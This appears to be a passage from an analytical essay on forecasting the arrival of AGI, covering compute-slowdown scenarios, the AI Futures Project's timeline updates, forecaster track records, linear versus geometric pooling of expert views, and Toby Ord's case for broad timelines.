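| What happens to the hazard rates | Chance of AGI in the next five years |
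|---|---|
| No slowdown | 40% |
| LLM route falls to half | 32% |
| Both routes fall to half | 23% |
| LLM route falls to zero | 19% |
| Both routes fall to a third | 16% |

The chance of AGI in the first five years was 50 per cent, so Patel and Todd are right that the odds could fall a long way. But "bust" is too strong, because even in the last row AGI has about a one in six chance of arriving in the second five years.

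The argument is also much stronger for LLMs than for new paradigms. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need very little compute, in which case a shortage of chips would hardly delay it. Someone who thinks many experiments fail for each one that succeeds should expect a longer delay. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the strongest assumption of this kind, that algorithmic progress depends only on the compute available for experiments. It also rules out the main way around the bottleneck, in which AI systems do so much research that algorithms keep improving without more chips.

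Todd describes a race between the limits on growth and AI's ability to fund its own development and contribute to the research, and expects the result to be clear between 2028 and 2032. He also thinks enormous revenue might lead suppliers to overcome some of the bottlenecks. His rough weights are 40 per cent for transformative AI within the next few years, 30 per cent for a slower path that still gets there before 2036, and 30 per cent for everything else. He warns that these can shift by 25 percentage points from day to day.

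The forecast can still be useful despite this instability, because a mixture reduces the effect. If *p* in the worked example moves by 25 percentage points, the ten-year chance of AGI moves by 10 points and the chance of a sudden arrival by less than 2.

Patel himself has become more confident about this decade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

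### The AI Futures Model and new paradigms

The most detailed forecasting models mostly describe a single route to AGI. In Davidson's earlier takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published, that route is improving and scaling up the current paradigm. Every software improvement counts as extra effective compute, and nobody discovers a new paradigm. The output of such a model belongs in the formula as F₁, and using it as the whole forecast amounts to setting *p* to 1.

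The AI Futures Model is similar. It starts from METR's trend in time horizons and a guess about the horizon AI needs to replace all of a company's programmers. From these it calculates how much effective compute an "automated coder" would take. It then simulates how fast effective compute grows as developers add chips and staff and as AI does more of the work. Later stages cover the automation of research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments) and continue to superintelligence.

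This approach doesn't model new paradigms separately. If past trends included some big ideas, extrapolating them assumes that similar ideas will keep coming at a similar rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasts with Lifland, asks whether to treat new paradigms instead as a yearly chance that the slope changes. He considers continual learning and learning from fewer examples the most plausible candidates for what LLMs lack. He thinks AI may be able to automate research without either, and that breakthroughs in both would soon follow. If he is right, LLMs could largely determine when AGI arrives even if they are not AGI themselves.

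The results also depend heavily on a few guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with 8 in its own model. One of the 33 sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, and changing it can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

In simulations from Kokotajlo's model, early AGI tends to come with a fast takeoff, because the assumptions that make AI good at speeding up research before full automation also make it good at this afterwards. Kokotajlo disagrees with the model's results for late AGI. He suspects that takeoff could be extremely fast in that case, because a huge amount of compute will have built up by then.

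Both views could be true. If LLMs are enough to reach AGI, faster progress could bring both an earlier arrival and a quicker takeoff. But later arrivals are more likely to come from a new paradigm, so in the worked example 29 per cent of arrivals in the first five years are sudden, compared with 35 per cent in the next five. An overhang would add to this effect. If the chance of a sudden takeoff from a new paradigm were 40 per cent in the first five years and 60 per cent in the next five, the overall chance of a sudden arrival would rise from 13 to 16 per cent after five years without AGI.

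### How the AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts

By August 2026 the group had two more ways to estimate the compute needed for an automated coder, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each put their own weights on the three methods and adjusted the result for considerations outside the model:

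| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are only about two years apart, but the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart, so most of the disagreement is about how long the wait could be if the current trend fails. These dates assume that developers go as fast as technically possible, so a complete forecast has to allow separately for a deliberate slowdown.

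Then METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. The group kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure. In those, the median arrival date for an AI able to replace all human researchers at a company was February 2027. The date was later when the histories also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. After considering simpler models too, all the forecasters now expect such an AI in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything follows before 2028.

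Filtering simulations like this is a sound way to update, but it is less reliable when so few match. Some may match for the wrong reasons, and a model that gave the evidence such a low probability may have the wrong structure. METR's estimate is also uncertain. The new dates are good evidence that F₁ should rise faster than the forecasters thought in August. They are weaker evidence about *p*, because they come from a model of the LLM route.

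### Which forecasters were wrong

Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

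Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most, but he still often underestimated its speed. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. It had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. He also gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for this was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem about the equations for fluid flow in September 2026.

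Todd attributes his errors to splitting the difference between trends, allowing too little for further acceleration, and misjudging how scores rise on a new benchmark. On many benchmarks, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a small early gain can be a sign that a large one is coming.

Other forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was close to the result on most benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where the forecast was 62 per cent and the result was 82. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

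Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January, Cotra gave a 60 per cent chance to time horizons of about 15 to 40 hours. She abandoned that forecast within two months, but METR's November figure, though measured on different tasks, was well inside the range.

The standard way to turn a track record into weights is to multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two forecasters start with equal weights, and one gave the actual result a 30 per cent chance while the other gave it 10 per cent. Their weights become 75 and 25 per cent. If they gave the same probabilities to the actual result of a second, unrelated question, their weights would become 90 and 10 per cent.

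But the questions Todd scored are related. Scores on mathematics and programming rose together, largely because developers had learned to use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Treating each benchmark as separate evidence would count one surprise several times. Todd's results are a good reason to give less weight to slow forecasts of LLM progress, but not to reduce that weight again for every benchmark.

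They should also move F₁ more than *p*. Rapid gains on benchmarks don't contradict Byrnes, who never expected LLMs to stop improving. The mathematical discoveries are stronger evidence, because some sceptics thought LLMs would never make any. If those discoveries were twice as likely if current methods are enough as if they aren't, someone who started with *p* at 20 per cent should raise it to 33 per cent.

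The AI Futures Project's work shows another way a forecaster could count evidence twice. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update added Claude Opus 4.6 to the data behind the time-horizon trend. The model also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. This is legitimate if the model was more useful than its horizon implied, but if he was impressed by the same long tasks that METR had measured, he counted them twice.

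In August Kokotajlo also used a longer doubling time for AI's help to programmers than the survey data implied, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt. That is sensible for his own forecast, but anyone who averages it with Lifland's gives Lifland's opinion extra weight.

### Combining experts who disagree

The mixture formula is an example of linear pooling, which averages the probabilities that different views give to the same event. Geometric pooling multiplies them instead, after raising each one to the power of its weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose two equally trusted experts divide their probability for AGI like this:

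| | Within 5 years | 5 to 15 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who trusts LLMs | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Expert who expects a plateau | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Linear pool | 45% | 17.5% | 37.5% |
| Geometric pool | 44% | 27% | 29% |

Linear pooling preserves the experts' disagreement, with most of the probability either early or late. Geometric pooling shifts probability to the middle period, making it more likely than either expert thinks. If the experts disagree about whether LLMs have what AGI needs, this shift is a mistake, since neither answer makes the middle period likely. If they are both roughly estimating the same quantity, such as how fast compute will grow, a compromise may be better than either estimate.

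Geometric pooling also lets any expert veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. If the second expert considered AGI within five years impossible, the geometric pool would be zero, however confident the first expert was, while the linear pool would be 40 per cent. Very low probabilities also pull the geometric pool down sharply. If two experts give an event chances of 1 and 50 per cent, the linear average is 25.5 per cent and the geometric one is 9 per cent. The choice of pooling method therefore matters for sudden takeoff, which some people consider nearly impossible and others expect.

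Geometric pooling has the advantage that its weights can stay fixed when new evidence arrives. If the experts agree on what the evidence implies, updating their forecasts and then pooling them gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating. With linear pooling, the weights have to change, as *p* did after five years without AGI. A forecaster can use both methods, pooling geometrically among experts who share a route and linearly across the two routes.

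Before pooling forecasts, it helps to find out what the experts disagree about. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between disagreements over what current approaches can achieve, how fast ability will rise, and how quickly AI will spread through the economy. In the mixture formula, the first concerns *p* and the dates, and the second concerns the takeoff chances. The third doesn't appear because the formula covers when AGI exists, not when people widely use it. Sarma and colleagues found that different definitions explain part of the disagreement. But even people with similar training, working at the same organisation and seeing the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

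### Ord's case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that most people should not choose between short and long timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of dates. Such confidence would mean thinking it very unlikely that an equally well-informed person sees things more clearly. His median date is 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

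Ord adds that many individual experts have broad distributions. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would come by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil, a prominent defender of long timelines, had very different medians for AI that could do almost all remote work, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast.

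The worked example supports him. Its inputs are fairly aggressive, giving AGI a 70 per cent chance of arriving within five years if current methods are enough. Yet the 80 per cent interval runs from about 11 months to 37 years with *p* at 50 per cent, and from about a year and a half to 64 years with *p* at 20 per cent. Being unsure which route is right is enough to make a person's forecast broad, even if they have a precise view of each route.

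One objection is that Ord's argument works best when experts are equally reliable. Todd's scoring suggests that they aren't, and that those who expect slower progress have recently made larger errors. This justifies moving some weight towards early dates, but not dropping the late ones, because 18 months of benchmark scores is a limited test of forecasts that extend for decades.

A broad forecast should still be updated on new evidence. Ord gave about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, but he wrote before METR's report on Anthropic. If an acceleration like the one in that report were three times as likely in worlds where transformative AI arrives within five years as in worlds where it doesn't, his estimate should have risen to 43 per cent. The forecast would still be broad, but a government would have good reason to act differently.

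A combined forecast can also be broad for the wrong reason. If one expert's date for AI that outperforms people is averaged with another's date for the automation of every job, some of the spread comes from the difference between the questions rather than from disagreement. A single broad curve also doesn't show why AGI might come late, which matters because a late arrival from a new paradigm could be much more sudden than one from slowly improving LLMs.

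Ord's practical advice holds despite these objections. He warns officials against choosing whichever credible date they prefer, and against waiting until the uncertainty disappears, since by then only crude responses would be possible. He wants governments to prepare more for early AI than its probability alone would suggest, because they will be least ready for it. But he also defends work that takes years to produce results, such as building new research fields, and notes that by 2035 the leading companies, governments and technologies may all have changed.

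### From a forecast to plans

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around a single date. They compare this to military planners, who prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. A mixture forecast divides easily into such scenarios. These are the chances from the worked example:

| Scenario | p = 50% | p = 20% |
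|---|---|---|
| Gradual arrival within 5 years | 35.7% | 23.5% |
| Sudden arrival within 5 years | 14.7% | 15.1% |
| Gradual arrival in years 6 to 10 | 12.8% | 10.9% |
| Sudden arrival in years 6 to 10 | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| No AGI within 10 years | 30% | 42% |

Two officials whose views on LLMs differ as much as those in these columns have good reason to disagree about retraining programmes for workers, which are most urgent if AGI arrives gradually and soon. But they should still agree closely on how much to spend on safeguards against a sudden arrival in the next five years.
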